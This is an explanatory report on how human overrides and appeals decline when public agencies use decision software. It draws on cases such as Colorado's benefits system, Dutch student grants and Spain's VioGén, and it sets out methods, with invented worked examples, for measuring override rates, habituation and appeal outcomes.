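# How human overrides and appeals can decline in automated administrative decisions

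## What overrides and appeals do, and how they can decline without a rule change

Public bodies in many countries use software to propose or make decisions about individuals, such as whether a family qualifies for food assistance, which report of child neglect warrants a visit, or whether a detained person is released. Two safeguards usually protect people from wrong results. The official with formal authority over the decision (such as a caseworker, assessor, police officer or judge) can depart from the software's recommendation, and the person affected can challenge the outcome afterwards. Both safeguards can remain in the statute and the staff manual while people use them less and less.

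An override is an official's departure from the software's recommendation. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by all cases in which the software gave a recommendation and an override was possible. Overriding requires discretion, the room an official has to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case. Hupe compared how lawyers and other scholars treat discretion and found that the concept has many sides, but this narrow sense is enough for counting overrides. Deference means accepting the recommendation without weighing the case independently. An official who studies the file and then agrees has not deferred, but the override rate does not distinguish this from deference. Appeal uptake is the share of adverse decisions that the people affected formally challenge, and the overturn rate is the share of those challenges that end with a change in the challenger's favour.

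### One claim, from data entry to appeal

Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes a hypothetical claim in Colorado's automated benefits system. A sixty-year-old woman who receives food stamps tells an eligibility worker that she lost her apartment, stayed with her sister for two weeks, and now lives on the street. US federal law counts people as homeless even while they stay in someone else's home, if the stay is temporary and lasts no more than ninety days. Homeless recipients can get extra income deductions, which can increase their benefit.

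The worker records this story by picking a living situation from a list and answering whether the woman is a "beggar". The real system did ask that question, though no federal or state policy required it. This is the first point where a human can prevent an error, because the worker can still ask about the sister before the story is reduced to menu choices.

The program then classifies the person as not homeless and sets the benefit amount on that basis. The mistake could come from the worker's reading of the two weeks, from the begging question, or from a programmer who coded a rule excluding anyone who stays with relatives. Citron documents that programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the Colorado system between September 2004 and April 2007. The worker now has the second chance to correct the error, by overriding the result, but in Citron's example she adopts it.

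The recipient then gets a notice. Citron found that such notices often gave little information about the reasons for a decision. The Colorado system also kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each step), so even a worker who wanted to help could not reconstruct what had happened. The recipient knows about her sister's spare room but has no way of knowing that it affected the decision.

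If she appeals anyway, a hearing officer has the last chance to correct the decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that review on request puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to ask for it. Citron expected hearing officers to presume that the computer was right. US courts generally disqualify an officer only for a personal stake or connection, so this presumption would not count as bias. An expert who could analyze the code might change the officer's mind, but courts would probably refuse to require one, because under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) they weigh the benefit of extra procedure against its cost.

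### Discretion before and after the computer

These problems predate software, and an office can lose much of its individual judgment without using computers. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have substantial say over what each person gets. He argued that their jobs contain a contradiction: the public expects them to respond to individuals, but they have so many cases that they must process people by routine and stereotype. They cope by narrowing their idea of the job to what they can do. Those who cannot stand the gap between the ideal and the practice tend to quit, leaving agencies with the staff it bothers least.

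*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes three kinds of bureaucracy, which differ in how much computers do. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official handles the whole case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, a computer assesses the case with some human intervention. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases, and the people who design the system make the choices that matter.

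Their main example is the Dutch student grant. Officials once knew many applicants personally, and would ring a student or a dean to ask how things were going. The department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it. Printed decisions needed fixed categories, and these required a standard assessment that settled in advance which facts to collect. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they accepted it. A new Student Finance Act wrote the assessment into law in detail only in 1986. Form processors then replaced the allocating officers, and a person reviewed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

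Officials stopped exercising judgment first, and the legislature ratified the change afterwards. Bovens and Zouridis describe this history but don't count how often officials pressed "reject", so their account is better evidence for the order of events than for the size of the decline.

Few people would want the old office back unchanged. Its officials once gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. Less discretion can mean fewer decisions of that kind. Scholars also disagree about whether discretion has shrunk everywhere. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, Evans and Harris return to Lipsky's work to examine the debate among social-work scholars over whether it survives in their field.

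### What "without a rule change" leaves out

From here on, "erosion" means a decline in overrides or appeals that was not caused by a rule, an order or the removal of the option. A manager who tells staff to follow the score has given an order. One who grades staff on how often they agree with the score has set a compliance target, which works much like an order. A designer who deletes the "reject" button has removed the option. None of these cases is erosion. In each, a particular person caused the decline, and a court or a minister can ask that person for reasons.

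A change in the law removed officials' discretion over Dutch traffic fines. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider a speeding driver's circumstances. The prosecutor might lower the fine, for example, if the driver could prove that a sign had been missing. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences into administrative law with fixed penalties, and Bovens and Zouridis report that the law no longer permitted that reduction. By contrast, the student-grant officers of the early 1980s could still reject a proposal but seldom did.

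Pressure differs from coercion and is within the scope of this report. A daily quota of closed cases pushes an official towards agreeing with the automated decision but leaves her free to disagree. The distinction is less clear when the quota is too high for anyone to meet while still reading the files.

### Agreement becomes quicker and safer

If a system shows an official a finished answer and a button to accept it, accepting takes a second, while rejecting requires the official to find a reason, type it in and perhaps defend it to a supervisor. Rejecting is also riskier. An official who accepts a bad recommendation can share the blame with the system and everyone who bought it, but one who rejects a good recommendation is blamed alone. Officials therefore tend to accept. Each time they do so without a problem, the next check feels less necessary, so they check less and find fewer reasons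 to override.

Part of this is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information contradicts it. Green separates errors of omission, where people fail to act because no alert appeared, from errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence. He cites studies in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Citron describes a slower effect, in which people who come to see themselves as data processors lose the motivation to learn the rules. Over the years they may also lose the skill to check a recommendation, so even officials who are willing to disagree might never see a reason to.

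The same habit can indirectly reduce appeals. If hearing officers also trust the computer, they overturn a smaller share of decisions, and claimants and their advisers learn that appealing is not worth the time.

Citron's evidence for this was partly indirect. She noted that benefit systems in Colorado, California and Texas produced vast numbers of wrong decisions even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalised them. She attributed this to trust in computers, drawing on research into flight crews and other operators of automated equipment. Her Colorado material complicates that explanation, because workers there knew that the system made mistakes and typed in fictitious data to get around them. Officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. These workers were in effect overriding the computer, but no override rate would record it.

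Interviews also suggest that practitioners don't readily defer to automated tools. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), spoke with thirteen child-services practitioners at four sites in Britain and the United States. Nine described combining the tool's output with their own judgment, some ignored the tool, and deference was rare. However, practitioners at two of the sites were not yet using the tool in daily work and answered hypothetically, and none of the tools had been in place for much more than a year. People who defer may also not describe themselves that way. I take the interviews as evidence that introducing a tool doesn't necessarily lead practitioners to defer to it right away, but they don't establish whether deference grows with use.

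### Contradicting evidence drops out

An official needs a reason to override a recommendation, and the reason is usually a fact that the software did not have. Such facts come from interviews, payslips, calls to employers and database matches. Once the software uses only certain fields, collecting other information starts to look wasteful. Staff stop calling employers, partly because the form has no box for the answer. Everything in the file then agrees with the recommendation because both come from the same data, so even a conscientious official can find nothing to object to.

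Citron gives two examples of how narrow the remaining pathways can become. For two years the Colorado website sent people who needed emergency help with their benefits to a telephone line with nine options, none of them for food stamps or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In Florida in 2005, the compulsory online application had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled such relatives to apply. Florida is not strictly a case of erosion, because eligibility workers could not overrule the menu and so had no override to neglect. But it shows how a form's design can determine the outcome of a case before any official sees it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts from one source of income data, is the best-known later example of a missing pathway.

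When a pathway is lost, claimants who hold the missing fact have a stronger case on appeal than before, because nobody has yet considered it. This should raise the overturn rate among those who do appeal. But uptake falls, because claimants now have to work out from a notice with little detail which fact was missing, find the document and present it themselves, and many will give up. An office that has stopped asking questions would therefore probably have a high overturn rate and low uptake.

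### Staff move from weighing cases to completing them

If software does the assessing, managers have less reason to employ assessors. They can cut posts or move people to data entry and clearing queues. The number of cases an office completes in a given time is easy to count, and an override lowers it. As officials get less time for each case, they also have less chance to act on doubts about a result. Appeals also decline because fewer staff are left to explain a decision to the person it affects, or help her see that she has grounds to object.

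Citron reports that Florida cut its social-services workforce by 43 per cent after automating benefits, and that Texas projected a 60 per cent cut in eligibility workers within two years. These figures don't measure overrides, and in principle an agency could spend the saved hours on its hardest cases, which might raise the override rate. One reason to doubt that this happens by itself is Lipsky's point that specialisation lets workers avoid seeing their work as a whole. A person who only enters forms has no occasion to ask whether the outcome makes sense. Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that agencies which automate give up the expertise that justifies their authority.

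### How the declines feed one another

Fewer staff means fewer phone calls, so less evidence reaches the file and officials find fewer reasons to disagree with the automated decision. As overrides become rare, each one looks unusual and needs more justification, which makes agreement even safer for officials. Managers then see a very low override rate and conclude, not unreasonably, that human review adds little and the office can manage with fewer reviewers.

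Overrides and appeals also help the people who maintain the software find its errors. In the Dutch student-grant system, for example, an administrative court rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. One successful challenge like this can correct a rule for everyone. When challenges stop, the faulty rule stays in place and the system appears to be working correctly.

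*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader argument about artificial intelligence. It argues that states serve people partly because they depend on people to run them, including officials who use discretion in applying the law, and that democratic processes could continue in form but lose meaning as AI takes over that work. The claim that overrides can decline in a benefits office is narrower and easier to check, and it can be true whether or not the broader argument is right. Evidence of such a decline would not prove the broader argument.

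### What the declines add up to

A simple calculation shows how the two safeguards combine. Take 1,000 wrong outputs, all of them harmful to the person concerned. Let *o* be the share that officials override, *a* the appeal uptake among the rest, and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed. The number left uncorrected is

1,000 × (1 − *o*) × (1 − *a* × *s*).

The figures below are invented. Between the two columns, the override share falls from 30 to 10 per cent and appeal uptake falls from 20 to 10 per cent, while 60 per cent of appeals succeed in both.

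| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Officials override | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions that reach people | 700 | 900 |
| People appeal | 140 | 90 |
| Appeals succeed | 84 | 54 |
| Errors that remain | 616 | 846 |

Most of the increase comes from the fall in overrides. If only the override share had fallen, 792 errors would remain, compared with 658 if only appeal uptake had fallen. Appeals are a poor substitute for overrides in this example because so few people file them. Uptake would have to rise from 20 per cent to about 53 per cent to hold the total at 616 after the fall in overrides.

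In the formula, *o* covers only wrong outputs, whereas a published override rate covers all outputs. Published overturn rates likewise differ from *s*. The formula holds only if every override of a wrong output produces the right answer. It also omits overrides that replace a correct output with a wrong one, which Green's review suggests are common.

Successful appeals in the table fall from 84 to 54, a drop of more than a third, while uncorrected errors rise by more than a third. An office that judged its software by the number of decisions it lost on appeal would record the drop as an improvement.

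## How a decline in overrides or appeals is measured

An agency can choose which recommendations to count in the denominator of its override rate. Suppose a benefits office runs 1,000 claims through a tool that recommends refusing 200 of them, and officials override 24 of the refusals and none of the approvals. They have overridden 2.4 per cent of all recommendations and 12 per cent of the refusals. Both figures are correct, but the higher one is more useful to claimants because it covers the recommendations that could hurt them.

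Comparisons over time are misleading when the denominator changes. If the office extends the tool to 1,000 routine renewals that officials always approve, the overall rate halves to 1.2 per cent, even though officials treat refusals as before. The rate also drops if the office counts decisions that the software issued before anyone could open the file. A fair comparison uses the same kinds of case in both years and counts only decisions an official could have changed.

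### Two explanations for the same fall

Even with a fixed denominator, the rate mixes the tool's errors with the officials' reactions to them. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *o* (as in the earlier calculation) the share of wrong outputs that officials override, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override. Then

override rate = *e* × *o* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In the invented example below, the override rate starts at 12 per cent and falls to 7.25 per cent for two different reasons.

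| | At the start | Tool errors halve | Officials catch fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is wrong (*e*) | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Errors that officials override (*o*) | 50% | 50% | 26.25% |
| Correct outputs that officials override (*f*) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Override rate | 12% | 7.25% | 7.25% |
| Uncaught errors, as a share of all cases | 10% | 5% | 14.75% |

For example, a tool might be wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If officials override half of the wrong outputs and 2.5 per cent of the correct ones, they override 12 per cent of all cases. If the tool's errors then halve, the override rate falls to 7.25 per cent. The rate falls by the same amount if the tool doesn't improve but officials become less watchful and override wrong outputs in only 5.25 per cent of all cases. Almost three times as many errors get through in the second scenario as in the first.

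A manager who also knew the tool's error rate could tell the two apart. If the tool is still wrong in 20 per cent of cases, officials must be catching fewer errors, because stopping all overrides of correct outputs would only lower the override rate to 10 per cent. But to find the error rate, someone has to re-decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendations. This takes staff time, and for questions such as whether a child is at risk, experts may not agree on the right answer.

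*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about reviewing software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. This is a little too strong. If a tool is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, an official's first 50 cases have about a 60 per cent chance of containing no errors. She might also read every file carefully and still miss the errors. But if she never overrides the tool in thousands of cases, her review isn't correcting anything.

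A change in the mix of cases can produce the same fall. Suppose officials override 4 per cent of recommendations in simple cases and 28 per cent in complicated ones. If a third of the cases are complicated, the overall rate is 12 per cent. If that share drops to about 13.5 per cent, the overall rate drops to 7.25 per cent, even though officials' behaviour hasn't changed. Publishing separate rates for each type of case would reveal this.

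Developers can also lower the override rate by retuning the tool to match officials. If they train it on past decisions, it learns to predict what an official would have done, so officials disagree with it less. If officials used to refuse people in hostels by mistake, the retuned tool refuses them too, and nobody overrides it. The officials sincerely agree with the tool, but that isn't evidence that the decisions are right. A record of software versions helps distinguish retuning from a habit of accepting the tool's output, since retuning should change the override rate on the day of the release, while habits usually take longer to form.

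### Overrides that leave no record

Officials can also get the result they want by changing what they enter into the software, in which case the log records that they accepted its output. The Colorado workers Citron describes did this by entering fictitious data. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena and colleagues, 2021) describes the practice in more detail at a child-welfare agency in the midwestern United States, where the researchers observed 55 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff members in 2019 and 2020.

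The state required the agency to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), in which caseworkers score a foster child's needs and behaviour. CANS was originally a way to plan services, but the state also used it to pay foster parents more for children with greater needs. Software converted the scores into a payment amount, and caseworkers had no discretion over the conversion. So when foster parents complained about the rate, caseworkers raised the scores to increase it. Half of the interviewees told Saxena and colleagues that new caseworkers learned to do this from coworkers and experience.

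Caseworkers had some good reasons for the adjustments, since children do badly when they move repeatedly between foster homes and a higher payment could keep a placement going. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) therefore describes the adjustments as "repair work", the extra work caseworkers do to make the algorithm work for their clients. But the same study found that some foster parents ran foster care like a business and routinely exaggerated children's behaviour to get more money. A supervisor in the 2021 study complained that staff were under pressure to score children higher. An official who altered an input might therefore have been using her judgment about the child or giving in to someone else's demands.

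The CANS payments don't strictly belong in an override rate, because caseworkers had no override option. Measurement is harder where an override exists but requires a written justification. Changing an input may then be easier than overriding, so the recorded rate can fall even though officials disagree with the tool as much as before. The changed inputs also make the data needed to evaluate the tool less reliable.

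Auditors could look for edits made after the software first displayed a result, or for scores that cluster just above a payment threshold. Neither would prove manipulation, since an official may be correcting a typing error. The agency's leaders resisted creating a single overall score for another assessment, and told the researchers that staff are more likely to manipulate assessments tied to a single metric.

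### Separating habituation from other changes

Comparing the override rates of long-term users and people who see the tool for the first time in the same month is a better test of habituation than comparing this year's rate with last year's. The year-on-year comparison is a poor test because officials gain experience, budgets change and different people apply.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) turns this idea into four estimands, or quantities to be estimated. The authors had healthcare mainly in mind, but the definitions work for any repeated decision. *Y* is the outcome of decision number *t*, and the decision-maker's history is a row of ones (she saw the tool's recommendation) and zeros (she didn't). The last digit stands for decision *t*.

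| Effect at decision *t* | Comparison | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | Always had the tool, against never had it | *Y*(1,…,1,1) − *Y*(0,…,0,0) |
| Immediate, δ | Has it for the first time at *t*, against never had it | *Y*(0,…,0,1) − *Y*(0,…,0,0) |
| Habituation, Δ | Always had it, against has it for the first time at *t* | *Y*(1,…,1,1) − *Y*(0,…,0,1) |
| Skilling, λ | Had it until *t* and then lost it, against never had it | *Y*(1,…,1,0) − *Y*(0,…,0,0) |

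Each effect is an average over all decision-makers. Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels the term for first-time users, so τ = δ + Δ. A negative skilling effect means that people who lose the tool do worse than if they had never used it.

These estimands are about outcomes, such as whether a patient gets the right diagnosis or a claimant the right benefit. To study overrides, we can replace *Y* with *Q*, which Wang and Baiocchi define as 1 when the decision matches the tool's recommendation and 0 when it doesn't. Among officials who see the recommendation, the override rate is 1 minus the average of *Q*.

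For example, suppose officials override 15 per cent of recommendations in the first month. A year later, long-term users override 5 per cent, and officials who have just received the tool override 12 per cent. Long-term users therefore agree with 95 per cent of recommendations and new users with 88 per cent, so the habituation effect on agreement is 7 percentage points. The other 3 points of the fall in overrides come from something that also affects new users, such as easier cases. An office that looked only at its long-term users would attribute all 10 points to habit.

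More agreement can also be an improvement. Wang and Baiocchi model a growing automation bias in which people agree more often with both right and wrong recommendations. Suppose the decision is yes or no, and the tool is right 80 per cent of the time. If an official replaces her own answer with the tool's in ten cases where they differ, she will on average gain eight correct decisions and lose two. This holds only if she was equally likely to disagree with the tool whether it was right or wrong. In the 12 per cent example above, ten of every twelve overrides corrected an error, so losing such overrides would make decisions worse. A study of habituation therefore needs data on outcomes as well as agreement.

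Wang and Baiocchi also distinguish two kinds of agreement that an override rate counts as the same. In an "always aligned" case, the official would make the recommended decision with or without the tool. In a "yielding" case, she follows the recommendation but would have decided differently without seeing it. Only yielding is a sign of the tool's influence, though an official can yield for good reasons. Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the recommendation, so researchers have to estimate the share of yielding cases by comparing groups.

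### A trial that switches the tool on and off

Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects by randomly assigning decision-makers to different schedules. Some have the tool throughout, some never have it, some get it at staggered dates, and some start with it and lose it at staggered dates. Wang and Baiocchi call this a stepped double wedge design, after the ordinary stepped wedge trial, which has only staggered starts.

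On any date, researchers can measure the habituation effect by comparing officials who have always had the tool with officials who have just received it. They can measure the skilling effect by comparing officials who have just lost the tool with officials who have never had it. For officials who can't see the tool, the software runs silently and records what it would have recommended. Researchers need these records to calculate how often unassisted officials agree with it. An agency could also run a new tool silently for a few months before launch to learn how often its officials would disagree with it without seeing its recommendations.

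The design requires that developers don't update the tool during the trial and that decision-makers don't influence one another. Colleagues in a benefits office talk, so researchers might have to randomise whole offices. The trial also needs many participants, because only some of them contribute to each comparison. Wang and Baiocchi used simulations to compare the design with the simpler method of showing the tool in randomly chosen cases. If long exposure raises the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points, their design estimates the global effect more accurately than the simpler method once there are about 175 decision-makers. If exposure adds only 5 points, it needs about 3,678 decision-makers to do so. Few agencies could run a trial that large, but the simpler method offers no straightforward estimate of habituation.

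Most researchers haven't tried to measure a decline in overrides or appeals. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed papers published between January 2023 and June 2026 and found 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions. Only 51 of them (18.6 per cent) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the tool was removed, although participants in every trial used a tool more than once. Three quarters took place in a laboratory or with written scenarios. The median number of decisions per participant was 28, which is too few to show much about years of daily use. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI research tool did the searching and screening, and Wang then corrected its data by hand.

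### How often officials see the tool

How often officials see recommendations may matter, as well as how long they have been seeing them. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model a judge who has a default decision for every case. They define her responsiveness as the probability that she follows a recommendation that conflicts with her default.

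In the exposure model, a judge's responsiveness to recommendations rises with the share of past cases in which she saw one. The reasoning is that people like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score in every case may build it into her routine, while one who sees it only occasionally may ignore it. In two other models, responsiveness falls, either because the tool flags more people as high risk than the judge has the capacity to deal with, or because she has seen it make mistakes.

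Under the exposure model, a trial that randomises recommendations by case understates the effect of full use. Suppose responsiveness is 30 per cent plus 40 per cent of the share of cases with a recommendation, and following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 25 percentage points. If each judge sees recommendations in half of her cases, responsiveness settles at 50 per cent, and the tool appears to add 12.5 points to the detention rate in those cases. If instead some of the same judges see recommendations in all of their cases and others in none, responsiveness in the first group is 70 per cent and the same tool adds 17.5 points. Under the capacity model, a trial that randomises by case overstates the effect of full use.

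An agency that pilots a tool in half of its cases could see overrides drop after the full launch and mistake this effect of wider use for a gradual loss of vigilance among reviewers.

Raji and Liu ran simulations using data from Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge had seen pretrial risk scores only in even-numbered cases. Dividing the scored cases differently among imaginary judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The imaginary judges were programmed to follow the model, so these figures show how much the trial design could matter but aren't evidence that real judges behave this way.

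### Checks on the review itself

An agency that can't run a trial can still collect better evidence than the override rate. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tells organisations to log every override with the reason for it, and to give reviewers manageable caseloads and enough time. The logged reasons help explain a fall in overrides. If "the tool missed a payslip" disappears from the log after the developers add payslip data, the tool has probably improved.

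Time per case is easy to record but hard to interpret, because officials can legitimately get faster with experience. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the median review time with the time available. The share of cases that officials accept in less time than it takes to read the file would probably be more informative, because even an experienced official cannot read a twenty-page file in four seconds.

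*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also suggests that officials write down their own judgment before they see the machine's. An agency can then count how often they change their minds towards the recommendation, which is close to a direct measure of yielding. However, the extra step may make officials more careful, so the result might not apply to an office that doesn't use it.

The most direct test of vigilance is to plant errors. A supervisor inserts recommendations she knows are wrong and counts how many the officials catch. With 40 planted errors, the officials in the worked example would catch about 20 at the start and 10 or 11 after becoming less watchful. If the tool had improved and the officials had stayed as watchful, they would still catch about 20. The ICO lists a similar exercise as an option, in which testers supply deliberately misleading information. The test cases have to be realistic,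 and someone has to make sure no real claimant loses a benefit because of one.

Asking officials how careful they are can't replace testing whether they catch errors, because a confident reviewer can do plenty of checking and still miss a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI programming agents, separately measures perceived oversight through participants' ratings of their own thoroughness, behavioural oversight through records of what participants did to check the work, and effective oversight through whether they found planted defects.

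A test also needs some correct recommendations, or officials could score perfectly by rejecting everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports on language models that check other systems' work. Giving these models a detailed record of how the work was done cut their miss rate from 1.4 to zero per cent, but raised false alarms on good work from 39 to 60 per cent. In a batch of 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. An agency that tracked only its human officials' catch rate could overlook a similar rise in false alarms. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

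In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control changes what officials see for reasons unrelated to the cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) analyses one such event, in which officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw wrong risk scores. Officials don't know they are in a test, so they have no reason to be more careful than usual. But accidents like this tend to be brief, and a single one can't show whether vigilance is declining.

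### From adverse decision to reversal

Appeals need to be counted separately from overrides. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making, distinguishes human involvement while a decision is being made from human intervention that a person requests afterwards. An agency that logs both as "changed by a human" can't tell whether its officials are catching errors or claimants are having to find them.

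An appeal has several stages, and people drop out at each one. A person has to receive notice of the adverse decision, challenge the decision in time and usually wait for a hearing.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions | 10,000 | |
| Notices that reach the person | 9,000 | 90% of adverse decisions |
| Challenges | 500 | 5% of adverse decisions (appeal uptake) |
| Challengers who withdraw | 100 | 20% of challenges |
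| Agency gives in before a hearing | 100 | 20% of challenges |
| Hearings | 300 | 60% of challenges |
| Reversals at a hearing | 180 | 60% of hearings |

The overturn rate is 56 per cent, because 280 of the 500 challenges end in the person's favour. An agency could also report 60 per cent (reversals per hearing), 36 per cent (hearing reversals per challenge) or 2.8 per cent (successful challenges per adverse decision). If it starts conceding cases it expects to lose before they reach a hearing, the reversal rate at hearings falls even though claimants win just as often overall.

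### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The 56 per cent does not show that more than half of all adverse decisions are mistaken, because people choose whether to appeal, and those who do may have very different cases from those who don't. Even if hearings and concessions always get the answer right, two agencies can publish identical appeal figures when one makes ten times as many errors as the other, as in the example below.

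| | Agency with few errors | Agency with many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Of these, wrong | 400 | 4,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 280 (70% of them) | 280 (7% of them) |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 220 (2.3% of them) | 220 (3.7% of them) |
| Appeal uptake | 5% | 5% |
| Overturn rate | 56% | 56% |

Without further information, the error rate could be anywhere from 2.8 per cent, if every unchallenged decision is right, to 97.8 per cent, if every one is wrong. The same caution applies to the often quoted overturn rates in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people.

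Even a fairly accurate system may have a high overturn rate. In *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, the ICO tells organisations to expect that many challenges could succeed. For example, a challenger may be an outlier whose circumstances differ from those in the data developers used to build the system, or she may expose a bad design choice, such as putting everyone aged 20 to 39 in one group. If people in these situations recognise the mistake and appeal more often than others, the overturn rate will overstate the error rate.

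Some people with strong cases never appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that they may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will count against them. Reversals are also an imperfect measure of error. A hearing officer may reverse a decision because of a document the agency never had, or uphold a wrong one because she trusts the computer. Finding the error rate requires independent reviewers to decide again a random sample of all adverse decisions, including unchallenged ones, with any evidence the agency lacked.

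### What a fall in uptake can mean

A fall in appeal uptake may mean that decisions have improved, that notices have got worse, or that people have given up hope of winning. The overturn rate only partly separates these explanations.

Better software might cut wrong adverse decisions at the agency with few errors from 400 to 100 in 10,000. If people remained as likely to appeal as before, uptake would fall from 5 to about 3 per cent and the overturn rate from 56 to about 24 per cent. If instead the decisions stayed the same but a confusing new notice made everyone half as likely to appeal, uptake would fall to 2.5 per cent and the overturn rate would stay at 56 per cent. A lower uptake with an unchanged overturn rate therefore suggests that something is discouraging people from appealing.

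Despair is harder to detect because when claimants give up on hearing officers who defer to the software, uptake and the overturn rate both fall, as they would if decisions had improved. An agency with an uptake of 3 per cent and an overturn rate of 24 per cent could have removed three quarters of its errors, or its appeal system could have stopped correcting them.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends tracking processing times, how accessible the procedure is, whether problems recur, and whether a different person re-examines the case. An agency could also send a clearer notice to a random half of the people it refuses. If more of them appeal, and they win as often as people who appeal after getting the old notice, then wrong refusals were going unchallenged because the old notice was unclear. This test wouldn't identify people who understood the notice but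 had stopped believing that anyone would listen. To find them, someone would have to ask people who didn't appeal why they didn't.

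## Police, job centres and immigration officers who almost always accept the software's result

Spanish police officers who assess the risk of repeat domestic violence reportedly keep the software's result in 95 per cent of cases. Auditors and journalists have repeated this figure for years, sometimes as proof that officers have stopped deciding for themselves. The system, VioGén, handles women's reports of violence by a current or former male partner and has run since 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. According to Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the Interior Ministry order containing its current rules, police had by then used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women.

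### From 35 answers to a level of protection

When a woman reports an assault, an officer goes through a form with her and marks each item as present or absent. The version introduced in March 2019 has 35 items. *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo* (2020), a manual for officers, includes items on whether the man has attacked other people or animals in the past year, whether he has a police record, and whether he has breached a court order. Officers can also use witnesses, police databases and physical evidence. The program adds up the weights assigned to the items marked present and converts the total into a risk level.

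The table combines figures from *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas did not have access to the software or its data. The score bands are from the form used before 2019.

| Risk level | Score | Police reassess the case | Share of active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible ("unappreciated") | up to 9.4 | no fixed interval given | 45.30% |
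| Low | up to 21.9 | every 60 days | 41.82% |
| Medium | up to 34.7 | every 30 days | 12.02% |
| High | up to 45.3 | within 7 days | 0.83% |
| Extreme | above 45.3 | within 72 hours | 0.02% |

Women at the lower levels mostly get follow-up calls. At the higher levels, police patrol near the woman's home and track the man's movements, and at the extreme level they may guard her around the clock. The developers set the score bands partly to match police resources for protection, so a "low" level reflects the number of available officers as well as the danger.

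Under the 2019 form, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. A ministry-linked book on VioGén, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, gives a reason to prefer overestimating risk. Police measures centre on the woman and barely restrict the accused man, so a false alarm does limited harm, while a high rate of missed danger among cases rated low-risk would be unacceptable.

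Because of this rule, the 95 per cent includes any cases in which an officer thought the level was too high but could not record that. The other 5 per cent are cases in which an officer raised the level. Officers also exercise judgment before the software produces a result, because they decide which of the 35 items are present. An officer who has just ticked "death threats" and "use of weapons" will often agree with the resulting level simply because it reflects her own view of the case.

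Raising a woman's risk level also creates work for the officer. An officer responsible for 100 women at low risk has to make about 50 reassessments a month, and would have to make 100 if they were at medium risk. A Spanish police union says that some officers are responsible for more than 100 women. The system therefore gives officers an incentive to keep levels low, though nobody has shown that they act on it.

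### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Eticas takes the figure from a doctoral thesis that J. Zurita Bayona submitted to the Autonomous University of Madrid in 2014. Catanzaro (2020), in *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, also attributes it to a 2014 study. The developers did not collect the cases for their next statistical model until late 2015, and they replaced the form again in 2019, so the thesis describes how officers responded to a tool that police no longer use.

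The figure appeared again in 2024 in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, which reports that police accept the scores "about 95% of the time, officials said". The article gives no period, sample or method, so the number isn't evidence of a second measurement. The officials may have had new data, or they may have been repeating the thesis.

The high acceptance rate does not show that overrides became less common. If the officials were repeating the thesis's figure, the rate was measured only once. If they had counted again, it had stayed about the same for ten years.

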